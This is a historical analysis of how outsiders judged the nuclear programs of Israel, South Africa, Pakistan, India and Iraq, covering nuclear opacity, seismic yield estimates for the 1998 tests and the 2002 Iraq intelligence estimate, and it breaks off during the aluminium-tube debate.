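Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, and most of his senior officials wanted to press Israel over its nuclear program. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, thought Israel might have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within the year. Joseph Sisco at the State Department thought Israel might be following a "last wire" approach, keeping every component ready and leaving only final assembly and testing. In June a CIA representative told a White House committee that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. Laird's deputy, David Packard, warned that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

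Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was less certain. In a draft memo to Nixon that July, he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He still hoped Israel would promise not to possess nuclear weapons, but he thought the real American aim might be to stop an Israeli bomb from becoming an established international fact. Nixon was "leery" of holding back the Phantoms, so Packard and the under secretary of state, Elliot Richardson, had nothing to threaten Rabin with when they questioned him on 29 July. They asked about the treaty, the missiles and whether "non-introduction" meant "non-possession", but Rabin gave no answers.

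Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September. Nobody has found a record of the conversation. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably acknowledged, at least tacitly, that Israel had the capability, but they present this as informed speculation. The terms are clearer, because Kissinger wrote afterwards that Nixon's main concern had been that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program".

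In October Rabin answered the question about possession by promising instead that Israel would not become a nuclear power. Kissinger asked him how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept the promise anyway. Its wording sounded enough like the treaty's to let the administration say that Israel had promised to remain non-nuclear, and it gave them "a rationale for standing down". In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, and in June the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next one.

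### Who knew, and whether it mattered

Scholars use the term "nuclear opacity" for Israel's policy of having nuclear weapons while neither confirming nor denying it. Cohen (2019), in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, describes Israel as the only nuclear-armed state that has never openly acknowledged its status.

The Federation of American Scientists, in a notice of Cohen's 2010 book, describes Israel's gain as deterrence without the political consequences of disclosure. The deterrence is hard to measure. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, after the press had reported that Israel probably had the bomb, but they were fighting for land Israel had taken in 1967. Nobody has shown that fear of the bomb kept their aims limited. The political consequences Israel avoided are easier to identify. Arab governments did not have to respond to a declared arsenal, and the Soviet Union did not have to answer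 Egyptian appeals for a matching one. In 1968, American officials had feared that Moscow might put nuclear weapons in Egypt. Washington could also keep promoting the Non-Proliferation Treaty without confronting a friend.

One could argue that informed governments knew the truth about Israel's weapons and that only its public status was ambiguous. There is much truth in this for Washington after 1969. *The New York Times* reported in July 1970 that the American government assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. In 1976 a CIA estimate of 10 to 20 weapons leaked, and Rabin, by then prime minister, told his cabinet that Israel "is not a nuclear power", according to the news agency JTA.

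The objection fails for the years when it would have mattered most to an attacker. Some CIA analysts had concluded by 1966 that Israel had a full weapons capability, but the State Department didn't hear of their conclusion. When Richard Helms, the agency's director, told President Johnson in 1968, Johnson reportedly ordered him to tell nobody else, not even the secretaries of state and defense. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, didn't know Israel had the weapons when he pressed it that autumn to sign a treaty that would have required it to give them up. Even in September 1969, a paper cleared by all the relevant agencies recorded that some officials doubted whether Israel had assembled a complete weapon. Egypt, which had threatened a preventive war, knew less than the Americans did.

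Whether a state is publicly recognized as nuclear-armed also matters. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israeli nuclear weapons. The CIA was willing to say that Israel had already produced them, but State Department officials wanted a much vaguer answer and refused to concur, even in a classified hearing. They gave little sign of having better evidence than the CIA. They objected because they feared that a plain statement, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact" and cause serious trouble in the Middle East and with American allies.

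### Vanunu and the warhead count

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked at Dimona for nine years, gave *The Sunday Times* of London about 60 photographs and a detailed description of the underground plant. Nuclear scientists questioned him for the newspaper, which published the story on 5 October 1986. By then, Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison. Francis Perrin, who had headed France's atomic energy commission in the 1950s, then confirmed that the French had helped to build the plutonium plant, as the committee of American specialists had reported in December 1960.

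Vanunu said that the plant separated about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. A reactor of this kind makes very roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. Israel had said in 1960 that Dimona's power would be 24 megawatts. Running for 300 days a year, it would make

24 × 300 × 1 g ≈ 7 kg

which is enough for one or two bombs. To make 40 kilograms it would have to run at about 133 megawatts, more than five times the declared power. Either Israel had enlarged the reactor a great deal or Vanunu's figure described the plant at its best, and experts still argue about which.

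*The Sunday Times* concluded that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons. Different assumptions about how much plutonium each bomb needs can produce a range like that. Making 40 kilograms of plutonium a year for twenty years would give 800 kilograms, enough for 200 bombs at the 4 kilograms per bomb that the US Department of Energy uses, or 100 at the IAEA's 8. At 20 kilograms a year, the totals would be 100 and 50.

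Later analysts have also counted the aircraft and missiles that could carry the warheads, because a state needn't turn all its plutonium into weapons. This usually gives a lower figure. In *Israeli nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2024) estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads: roughly 30 bombs for aircraft, 50 warheads for Jericho missiles and 10 for cruise missiles on submarines. They note that some analysts go as high as 300. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that publishes their work, still gave 90 for January 2026 and adds that there is no conclusive open-source evidence that Israel has ever tested a nuclear weapon. The estimate may have stayed the same only because outsiders have learned nothing new about the arsenal, which Israel keeps secret.

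### South Africa's six bombs

In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that a Soviet satellite had photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it within days. Several governments protested, and later that month President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test.

This detection of test preparations was fast and accurate, but South Africa didn't yet have a bomb. Its enrichment plant hadn't made enough uranium for one, and its engineers had planned to begin with a trial without the uranium core. After they abandoned the site, there was much less for a satellite to detect. Over the next twelve years South Africa finished six gun-type bombs. Its leaders intended to keep them secret, to reveal them privately to Western governments if the country came under serious threat, and to announce or test one only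 if that failed. The purpose of a test would have been to get attention. In the late 1980s engineers went back and prepared one of the Kalahari shafts for possible use.

President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. On 24 March 1993, after IAEA inspectors had been checking the country's nuclear material for more than a year, he told parliament that it had built six of a planned seven bombs. Foreign intelligence agencies had long suspected a weapons program, but the public did not learn that South Africa had been nuclear-armed until after it had dismantled its bombs.

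Washington lost little by accusing South Africa in 1977, because the country was already isolated over apartheid and the Soviets had the same evidence. Washington would have lost far more by accusing Pakistan in the 1980s.

### Pakistan and the annual certificate

In the 1970s and 1980s Congress passed three laws, each named after its Senate sponsor, that tied American aid to a country's nuclear conduct. Each law set the threshold at a different point.

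| Amendment | Year | What would end most American aid |
|---|---|---|
| Symington | 1976 | Trading in enrichment technology without full international safeguards |
| Glenn | 1977 | Doing the same with reprocessing technology, or exploding a nuclear device |
| Pressler | 1985 | For Pakistan only, the lack of a yearly presidential certificate that it had no nuclear device |

President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment in April 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the amendment for six years, and President Reagan offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. Pakistan continued its enrichment work, but this no longer led to a cutoff of aid under the amendment.

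The Pressler Amendment began as a concession, though it now looks like a punishment. Some senators had wanted the president to certify that Pakistan was not even developing a bomb, which Reagan could not honestly have done. The version that passed only required him to certify that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. This wording could be read to allow an unassembled bomb. In 1968 Warnke had told Israel that a full set of components counted as a weapon, but a narrower reading suited Washington better when aid to an ally was at stake.

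Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certificate every year through 1989, though it became harder to defend. In March 1987 Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, told *Time* magazine that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished, and Reagan certified again that December. In his November 1988 letter to Congress, Reagan warned that later certificates might require judgments that no president could make with any certainty.

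In October 1990 Bush did not certify, and the United States stopped most aid and the delivery of F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, and many Pakistanis concluded that the Americans acknowledged the bomb only once they no longer needed Pakistan. The timing partly supports them, but Bush had certified once more after the Soviet withdrawal, and American intelligence reportedly learned in 1990 that Pakistan had gone further and machined uranium into bomb cores. The evidence and the American incentive changed within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The earlier certifications are better evidence of reluctance, because the administration kept certifying each year even as it learned more about the program.

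The law also affected Pakistan's behavior. Pakistan could enrich uranium, shape the cores and perfect the explosives, but it had good reason not to assemble a device and, under the Glenn Amendment, a stronger reason not to explode one. In February 1992 its foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, told *The Washington Post* that Pakistan had the components for at least one bomb, including the core. By Warnke's definition, Pakistan was nuclear-armed six years before it tested.

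## What did announced tests settle? India in 1974 and 1998

Pakistan had the parts of a bomb for years before it exploded one, whereas India exploded a device and then left its status unclear for 24 years. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion beneath the Thar desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, but called it peaceful and said it would not build weapons. It did not test again until May 1998, when it announced five explosions in three days and its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, declared India a nuclear-weapons state. After that, few people doubted that India had the bomb, but Indian and foreign scientists still disagree about how powerful the explosions were and whether the largest device worked.

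### The peaceful explosion of 1974

American agencies had followed India's nuclear program since the 1950s, and in 1965 they had suggested that India might present an underground test as peaceful. The 1974 test still surprised them. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson 2006), a guide to 40 declassified documents, reports that the agencies' post-mortem blamed the low priority they had given India and poor communication among their offices. Each office had assumed that the "other guy" was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. State Department analysts had warned in February 1972 that they couldn't rule out a test in the near future, and Burr found that secret sources were then reporting that one was close.

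A nuclear explosion can in principle dig a crater or release natural gas from rock, and the United States had tried both. But a device that does this could also destroy a city, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban covers "peaceful" explosives too. India never signed the treaty. Richelson counts India as the world's seventh nuclear power from the day of its 1974 test. Yet in July 1988 the CIA titled a report *India's Potential to Build a Nuclear Weapon*. The explosion had shown that India could make a nuclear device, but other governments still had to guess whether it was making weapons.

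Even the yield of the 1974 test was doubtful. India's official figure was 12 kilotons, but two former heads of its Atomic Energy Commission later said it was lower, according to Sublette (2001), *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?*. Homi Sethna, who had announced the yield in 1974, admitted in 1996 that it had been much lower, and P. K. Iyengar, second-in-command of the project, put it at 8 to 10 kilotons. Sublette estimates about 8 by comparing the crater with those of two American tests, one just deep enough to contain the blast and one slightly too shallow. He argues that at 13 kilotons the Indian device would have blown the ground open. Toft (2003), in *De kjernefysiske prøvesprengningene i India og Pakistan (1974 og 1998)*, a Norwegian defense study, concludes instead that the test was probably a success at about the announced yield. The question became important again in 1998,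 because estimates of the later explosions' size depend partly on the size of this one.

### What India learned in 1995

In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for another test at Pokhran. Emails among American arms control officials, which Burr has published, show how hard the pictures were to interpret. One official found it all "clear as mud". Cables that might have led to instruments in a test shaft seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle.

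That December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed one of the photographs to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. President Clinton telephoned the prime minister, Narasimha Rao. No test followed. Many observers credited the American pressure, but the documents make that less certain. Rao had authorized the preparations but was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. A State Department analyst wrote in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists get ready without letting them go ahead.

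India also learned from the confrontation what the satellites could see. When its scientists prepared again in 1998, they concealed their work at Pokhran far better, and only a small circle of ministers and officials seems to have known the plan. Washington could hardly have avoided revealing something, since it had to use its intelligence to press Rao, but it could have done so without showing the photograph.

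### The surprise of May 1998

India hid its preparations, but the party that ordered them had been fairly open about its nuclear aims. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) promised in its 1998 manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report to Congress (Best, 1998). Vajpayee had already ordered test preparations in 1996, during a first term that lasted 13 days. A few months after losing office, he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy told Washington that he and his party would favor a test.

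The new government survived a confidence vote on 28 March 1998 by 275 votes to 260. On 9 April Vajpayee told his two chief weapons scientists to set a date for the tests, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state*. On 13 April a CIA paper on the new government suggested that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent. On 14 April the American ambassador to the United Nations, Bill Richardson, raised nuclear policy in New Delhi. Indian leaders indicated that they would do nothing hasty and were starting a full review of security policy.

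On 11 May India announced three tests. The White House had received no warning. By that afternoon the national security adviser still had no independent confirmation that the tests had happened (Pike, 1998, *A Major Intelligence Failure*). George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, said, "We did not get it right. Period." He gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out why.

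Jeremiah's report is still secret, but he described its main findings to reporters on 2 June. Part of the problem was that American satellites photographed Pokhran regularly but not constantly, because hostile states and places where American troops were deployed took priority. The agencies also took more pictures than their analysts could study, and only one analyst was regularly assigned to the site. When Jeremiah had ten analysts review the evidence for five days, they could piece together signs of a test. But similar activity had gone on at Pokhran for much of the decade, so in May an analyst would have had to notice that the latest activity was different.

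Jeremiah put at least as much weight on the assumptions of analysts and policymakers. They expected the BJP to behave like a Western party, which might drop a campaign promise once it saw the consequences of keeping it. They could not see why India would risk economic sanctions when nothing forced it to test. In 1949 American analysts had underestimated Soviet capabilities, but in 1998 they knew India's capabilities and misjudged its intentions. Jeremiah wanted the agencies to consult outside experts and to have someone argue the contrary case. He said he didn't think better intelligence could have stopped the test.

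The agencies had made the opposite mistake nine months earlier. In August 1997 satellites saw activity at Russia's Arctic test site that looked like preparations for a nuclear test, and on August 16 seismometers recorded a small event in the region. The United States formally told Russia that it had probably carried out a nuclear explosion. According to *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998), the event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, more than 130 kilometers from the site. American analysts had left out data from stations outside their network, including a Finnish one that would have ruled out the test site. The activity at the site may have been for experiments with ordinary explosives, which the test-ban treaty allows and which need almost the same preparations as a nuclear test.

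### From magnitude to yield

India said it had set off three devices simultaneously on 11 May: a 43-kiloton thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, a 12-kiloton fission bomb, and a 0.2-kiloton device. The explosions registered at 62 of the stations that fed the test-ban treaty's prototype data center. The signals were unmistakably explosive, and nobody disputes that India tested that day.

The size of the signal was harder to reconcile with the announcement. Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude, which measures the amplitude of the waves on a logarithmic scale. For the old, hard rock at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the relation as

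magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

India's claimed total of about 55 kilotons should then have produced a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 × 1.74 ≈ 5.76

The US Geological Survey's revised figure was 5.2. Solving for the yield gives

log₁₀(yield) = (5.2 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 1

or 10 kilotons, less than a fifth of the claim. Small errors in magnitude matter a good deal here. An error of 0.1 changes the yield by more than a third, and UCSD's *1998 India underground nuclear tests*, a page by seismologists in San Diego, lists three early magnitudes, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4. By the same formula, these correspond to about 5, 10 and 19 kilotons.

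Local geology matters even more. Rock in a region with active faults absorbs more of the energy, so the same bomb produces a weaker signal. For the Nevada test site, Khalturin and his co-authors give the formula 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield), by which a magnitude of 5.2 corresponds to 38 kilotons. A Soviet explosion of 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk would have had a magnitude of about 6.1, and applying the Nevada formula to it would give roughly 470 kilotons. American seismologists once put some Soviet tests at 300 to 500 kilotons because they used the wrong formula. Joint experiments later supported the Soviet figure of about 150.

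Indian weapons scientists cited that episode in Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998), *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*. They argued that foreigners were now making the reverse mistake by treating Pokhran as if it were Semipalatinsk. They calibrated their formula on the 1974 test and lowered its constant from 4.45 to 4.05. They also raised the magnitude from 5.2 to 5.39, arguing that the waves from the two large devices had partly cancelled each other out except toward the north and south, because the shafts were a kilometer apart on an east–west line.

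| Magnitude | Rock assumed | Total yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Like Semipalatinsk | 10 kt |
| 5.2 | Like Nevada | 38 kt |
| 5.2 | Calibrated on the 1974 test | 34 kt |
| 5.39 | Calibrated on the 1974 test | 61 kt |

The Indian scientists themselves got 58 kilotons because they used a slightly steeper formula. Reaching the official claim requires both of their changes.

The change to the magnitude is the weaker of the two. Frontline's *Spectral defence* gives the speed of the waves as 5 to 10 kilometers a second, so one kilometer changes their arrival time by at most a fifth of a second. Their crests are typically about a second apart, so the cancellation should be small. Sikka and colleagues replied that readings from 160 stations did peak toward the north, and that critics had used data with few northern stations. Van der Vink and colleagues rejected the argument because the stations were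 widely spread and recorded waves of many periods.

Calibrating on the 1974 test makes sense because the 1998 explosions took place in the same area, but it only works if the 1974 yield is right. The Indian scientists calculated that the 1998 explosions were about 4.5 times as powerful and multiplied by 12 or 13 kilotons. With Iyengar's lowest figure for 1974, 8 kilotons, the same ratio gives only 36. *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998* (Douglas et al., 2001) compared the 1974 and 1998 signals at twelve stations that had recorded both. It found a maximum of about 40 kilotons for 1998 if the 1974 test was 13 kilotons, and about 25 if it was 8. Surface waves gave an estimate of 15 to 20 kilotons, and the paper concluded that the true figure was closer to 20 than to 60.

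The surface waves may be less reliable than they look. In *The May 18, 1998 Indian Nuclear Test Seismograms at station NIL* (2005; the title misdates the test), scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that the surface waves at one Pakistani station were upside down. They think the explosion released stress already stored in the rock, like a small earthquake, and that this overwhelmed the signal from the bomb. Sikka and colleagues had also used surface waves, from which they estimated a yield of 58 kilotons.

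Outsiders can be fairly confident that the explosions were smaller than India announced, but they can't tell whether the total was 12 kilotons or 25. Van der Vink and colleagues put it at about 12 kilotons, with a possible range of 5 to 25, and American weapons scientists said 15 to 25, according to Physics Today (1998).

### Did the hydrogen bomb work?

In a typical thermonuclear weapon, a fission bomb sets off a second stage containing fusion fuel, which can make the explosion much larger. If the total yield on 11 May was 20 kilotons and the separate fission bomb produced its announced 12, the thermonuclear device produced only about 8 of the 43 it was supposed to yield. The obvious explanation is that the second stage failed to burn properly. Jeffrey Lewis reports in *India's H Bomb Revisited* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that American officials told a trade journal in 1998 that Livermore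 analysts had reached this conclusion. Iyengar thought perhaps less than a tenth of the fusion fuel had burned.

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed the preparations at the test site in 1998, said that the thermonuclear device had yielded much less than India claimed. This was a remarkable admission from someone in his position, but in the statement he cited seismic measurements and foreign experts and added little new evidence. Like Iyengar, he also wanted India to test again and stay out of the test-ban treaty, and the device's failure would be a good argument for both.

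The Indian government stood by its figures. *The recent Indian nuclear tests* (Sikka, Nair and colleagues, 2000), co-written by two leaders of the weapons program, reported that the seismic yield agreed with radiochemical measurements of material from around the explosion. Radiochemistry is a much better method than seismology, but outsiders couldn't check the result without their own samples, which could reveal the design of the bomb. The Indian scientists also argued that yield alone can't show what kind of device exploded, because thermonuclear devices have been tested at as little as 2.3 kilotons. Toft thinks India probably set off a two-stage thermonuclear experiment, though not necessarily a finished weapon.

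A failed hydrogen bomb test would not have been unusual. Lewis notes that Livermore's first attempt at a hydrogen bomb and China's second thermonuclear test both failed. India would still have been nuclear-armed, since a fission bomb is enough for that, but it would not have had the much more powerful weapon it had announced.

### The tests nobody recorded

India announced two more explosions on 13 May, with a combined yield of about 0.8 kilotons. A seismic station at Nilore, Pakistan, about 750 kilometers from the site, recorded no signal from them. Van der Vink and colleagues calculated that the station should have detected any event there above magnitude 2.5, which they equated with about 10 tons of explosive, or at most 100 tons if the geology was unfavorable.

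Indian press releases said that the devices had exploded in a sand dune. Loose sand muffles an explosion, and Sikka and colleagues argued that, if their yield for 11 May was correct, the smallest explosion Nilore could detect would be between 0.1 and 1 kiloton. That would put the announced yields close to the detection limit. The two explosions may therefore have been about as large as announced or much weaker, and no seismic record available outside India can show which.

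### Pakistan and North Korea

American agencies did expect Pakistan to test in response to India. Pakistan had prepared over many years and could test at short notice. On 28 May the Nilore station stopped transmitting data two hours before Pakistan's first explosions, but seismometers in other countries recorded them. Pakistan announced five explosions that day and a sixth on 30 May.

Pakistan's claims raised the same doubts. According to van der Vink and colleagues, Pakistan announced a total of 40 to 45 kilotons for the first day and 15 to 18 for the second, but they estimated about 10 and 5 from the magnitudes, 4.6 and 4.3. The Semipalatinsk formula would give less than 2 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.6, so they must have assumed different rock or adjusted the magnitude. The number of explosions is also uncertain. UCSD's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests* gives two to five for the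 first day, and Toft thinks that Pakistan probably exaggerated. Devices that explode almost together look like one event from far away, so a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union counted all explosions within a tenth of a second and a circle two kilometers across as a single test.

North Korea's first test, in October 2006, left more doubt than India's tests about whether the country had a working bomb. UCSD lists the test at magnitude 4.2, which by the Semipalatinsk formula is a little under half a kiloton. India's yields, though disputed, were large enough to destroy the center of a city, whereas North Korea's bomb appeared to have mostly failed. Its neighbors now knew that it was willing to test and wanted the world to know it, but they could not tell whether it had a usable weapon. Even a partial failure gave its engineers data for the next attempt.

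### What other governments could rely on

India had shown in 1974 that it could make a nuclear explosion, and specialists had since assumed it could do so again whenever it chose. Its tests in May 1998 added mostly political information. India now said openly that it was nuclear-armed and had accepted sanctions to prove it. Pakistan responded within 17 days, long before seismologists had settled how large the Indian explosions were.

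The announcements were unreliable evidence of what the weapons could do. Vajpayee led a shaky coalition, the tests were popular with his voters, and Pakistan's government felt it had to match India. Van der Vink and colleagues observe that a country making such a show of strength can't be relied on to assess its own technology objectively. A rival that doubts the claims still has to decide how far to act on its doubts. If Pakistan's planners wrongly assumed that India's hydrogen bomb had failed, they would underestimate the damage from an Indian attack many times over.

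The tests revealed even less about how many weapons either country had or how soon it could use them. India had a nuclear explosive in 1974 but, as Hymans noted, still lacked a credible retaliatory force when it declared itself a nuclear-weapons state in 1998.

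## What happened when judgments of a program were wrong? Iraq from 1981 to 2003

Iraq never finished a nuclear device, so foreign governments could not measure an explosion there as they had in India. They judged its nuclear program from purchases, buildings, defectors' stories and inspections, and made two large mistakes in opposite directions. Before 1991 they missed most of a secret effort to enrich uranium. In October 2002 most American agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, which it had ended in 1991. The United States invaded in March 2003.

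### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France but not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Many people came to see the raid as proof that preventive attacks can work. A writer quoted on the blog Duck of Minerva credited it with halting Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out".

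Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 make this hard to believe. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes from them in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a secret weapons program where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarizes her work and adds that the program had been drifting before the raid and that Osirak was poorly designed for weapons work.

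The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, saw more continuity. According to *Nuclear*, a volume of the group's 2004 report, Saddam had been buying foreign nuclear plants since the 1970s to support a weapons program, and losing the reactor pushed him toward a more secret method. On that reading, Iraq was already pursuing a bomb before the raid, and the raid changed its method.

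The dates are inconclusive. In January 1982, seven months after the raid, Iraq set up an enrichment research office, which supports Braut-Hegghammer. But the office had no more than several hundred staff, and Iraq took few serious steps until about 1987. By then it had been fighting Iran for almost seven years, which was reason enough to want a bomb. Some of Iraq's secrecy also predated the raid, since it had bought uranium from Niger in March 1981 without telling the IAEA. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in nuclear scientists and money. It cites the raid as a case of the "preventive war paradox", in which a successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

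The raid's effect on what outsiders could see is clearer. Osirak was a large, French-designed building at a site the IAEA inspected. Iraq replaced it with a program it hid from everyone. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such attacks can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, and something like this seems to have happened in the 1980s.

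### What outsiders missed before 1991

Iraq tried several ways to enrich uranium. Its largest effort was electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more than the rest. Iraq began building a large plant for this at Tarmiya in late 1987. From August 1988, German engineers also supplied centrifuge designs from the European company Urenco, and by mid-1990 Iraq had built two centrifuges with carbon-fiber rotors (the spinning tubes inside).

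After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program to make one bomb. It planned to take the enriched fuel from its research reactors, which was under IAEA safeguards, and enrich some of it further in 50 centrifuges. When the program stopped in early 1991, it had several thousand staff and a rough weapon design, but only one centrifuge running on a test stand and a few micrograms of enriched uranium from Tarmiya.

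In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed in 2004, recounts the agencies' surprise after the war that Iraq's effort had gone "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". American bombers hit most of the main nuclear sites in 1991, but not the centrifuge research center at Rashdiya or the production site at Al Furat, because nobody had found them.

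With one working centrifuge, Iraq might still have needed years to make a bomb, so the date in the 1990 estimate may have been less wrong than it looked. The worse mistake was assuming that a program didn't exist because analysts hadn't detected it.

Iraq then gave them good reason to distrust it. It left the secret program out of its first declaration to the United Nations, in April 1991, and admitted to large-scale enrichment only after inspectors seized some of the equipment that summer. Iraq concealed much of the centrifuge work until Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the program, defected in August 1995. Even then, the chief centrifuge scientist kept a set of documents and parts at his home, where inspectors never found them.

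### The estimate of October 2002

For most of the 1990s, American analysts thought that Iraq wanted to restart its nuclear program but had not done so. If it did restart, they expected it to need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. In 1997, six years after the war, they had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted, but they could not be sure whether the five to seven years had already begun. United Nations inspectors left in December 1998. Two years later, American agencies still saw no major steps toward rebuilding the program.

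In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former IAEA inspector remembers a general agreement by 1998 that Iraq's weapons programs were "completely dead". American assessments before 2002 were never that confident, but they were much more cautious than the 2002 assessment.

The change began in March 2001, when the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were meant for centrifuge rotors. According to a paper by the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the United States told China, which was exporting the tubes, that it was prepared to use military force to stop the shipment. American officials obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad.

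In September 2002, during the debate over military action, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies had never written one on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons). They finished this one within weeks.

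In the National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), most agencies judged that Iraq was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". They did not think Iraq had a bomb or enough material for one. They expected it to have a weapon between 2007 and 2009, or within several months to a year if it got the material from abroad.

The agencies had only moderate confidence in the 2007–2009 forecast (*Key Judgments*, reprinted in the Congressional Record by King, 2003). But they also had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its "chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs", which a hurried reader could easily take as high confidence in the nuclear finding. They were also highly confident that they were failing to detect parts of these programs. Analysts saw little of the programs in 2002 and concluded that Iraq was hiding the rest, whereas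 in 1990 they had taken the lack of any visible coordinated program to mean that there wasn't one.

Two agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) thought the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive program to get nuclear weapons, and declined to predict when Iraq might have one. The Department of Energy, which employs most of the government's nuclear experts, agreed with INR that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, but agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its program.

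The Department of Energy's position was odd because the tubes were the majority's main evidence. Without them, the department had to rely on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, the regrouping of some nuclear scientists, activity at a few sites, and a report about uranium from Niger. The department's analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its program, though he also said nobody had pressured the department.

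### Rockets or centrifuges?

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall of the rotor. Everyone agreed that Iraq could in principle make rotors from these tubes. But the Energy Department thought they were meant for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi copy of the Italian Medusa artillery rocket. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought this very unlikely, and two other agencies sided with them.

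| Feature | Centrifuge reading | Rocket reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy, 7075-T6 aluminum | Suggested a nuclear use | Fourteen other countries had made rockets from it, and Iraq had declared its own use of it in 1996 |
| Outer diameter, 81 mm | Close to an old centrifuge design | Exactly the size of the Nasser 81 |
| Tight tolerances | Far stricter than a rocket needs | Looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed, and inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision |
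| Price, up to $17.50 each | High, so the purchase was a priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the tight tolerances |

The dimensions were a problem for the centrifuge reading. The rocket tubes were 81 millimeters across on the outside and 74.4 on the inside, so the walls were

(81 − 74.4) / 2 = 3.3 mm

thick. The CIA compared the tubes with a centrifuge by the engineer Gernot Zippe, whose published design it read as allowing walls of 1.0 to 2.8 millimeters. Even on that generous reading, the walls were too thick. The CIA also pointed to thicker-walled rotors that Iraq had tried before 1991, based on an older design by the American physicist Jesse Beams. The Energy Department replied that nobody, including Beams, had ever made that design work beyond a pilot plant.

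The quantities were also strange. By the estimate's figures, 25,000 centrifuges made from such tubes would produce enough uranium for about two bombs a year, but Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. No country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many, while an army could easily use that many rockets. INR also noticed that Iraq had made surprisingly little effort to keep the purchases secret.

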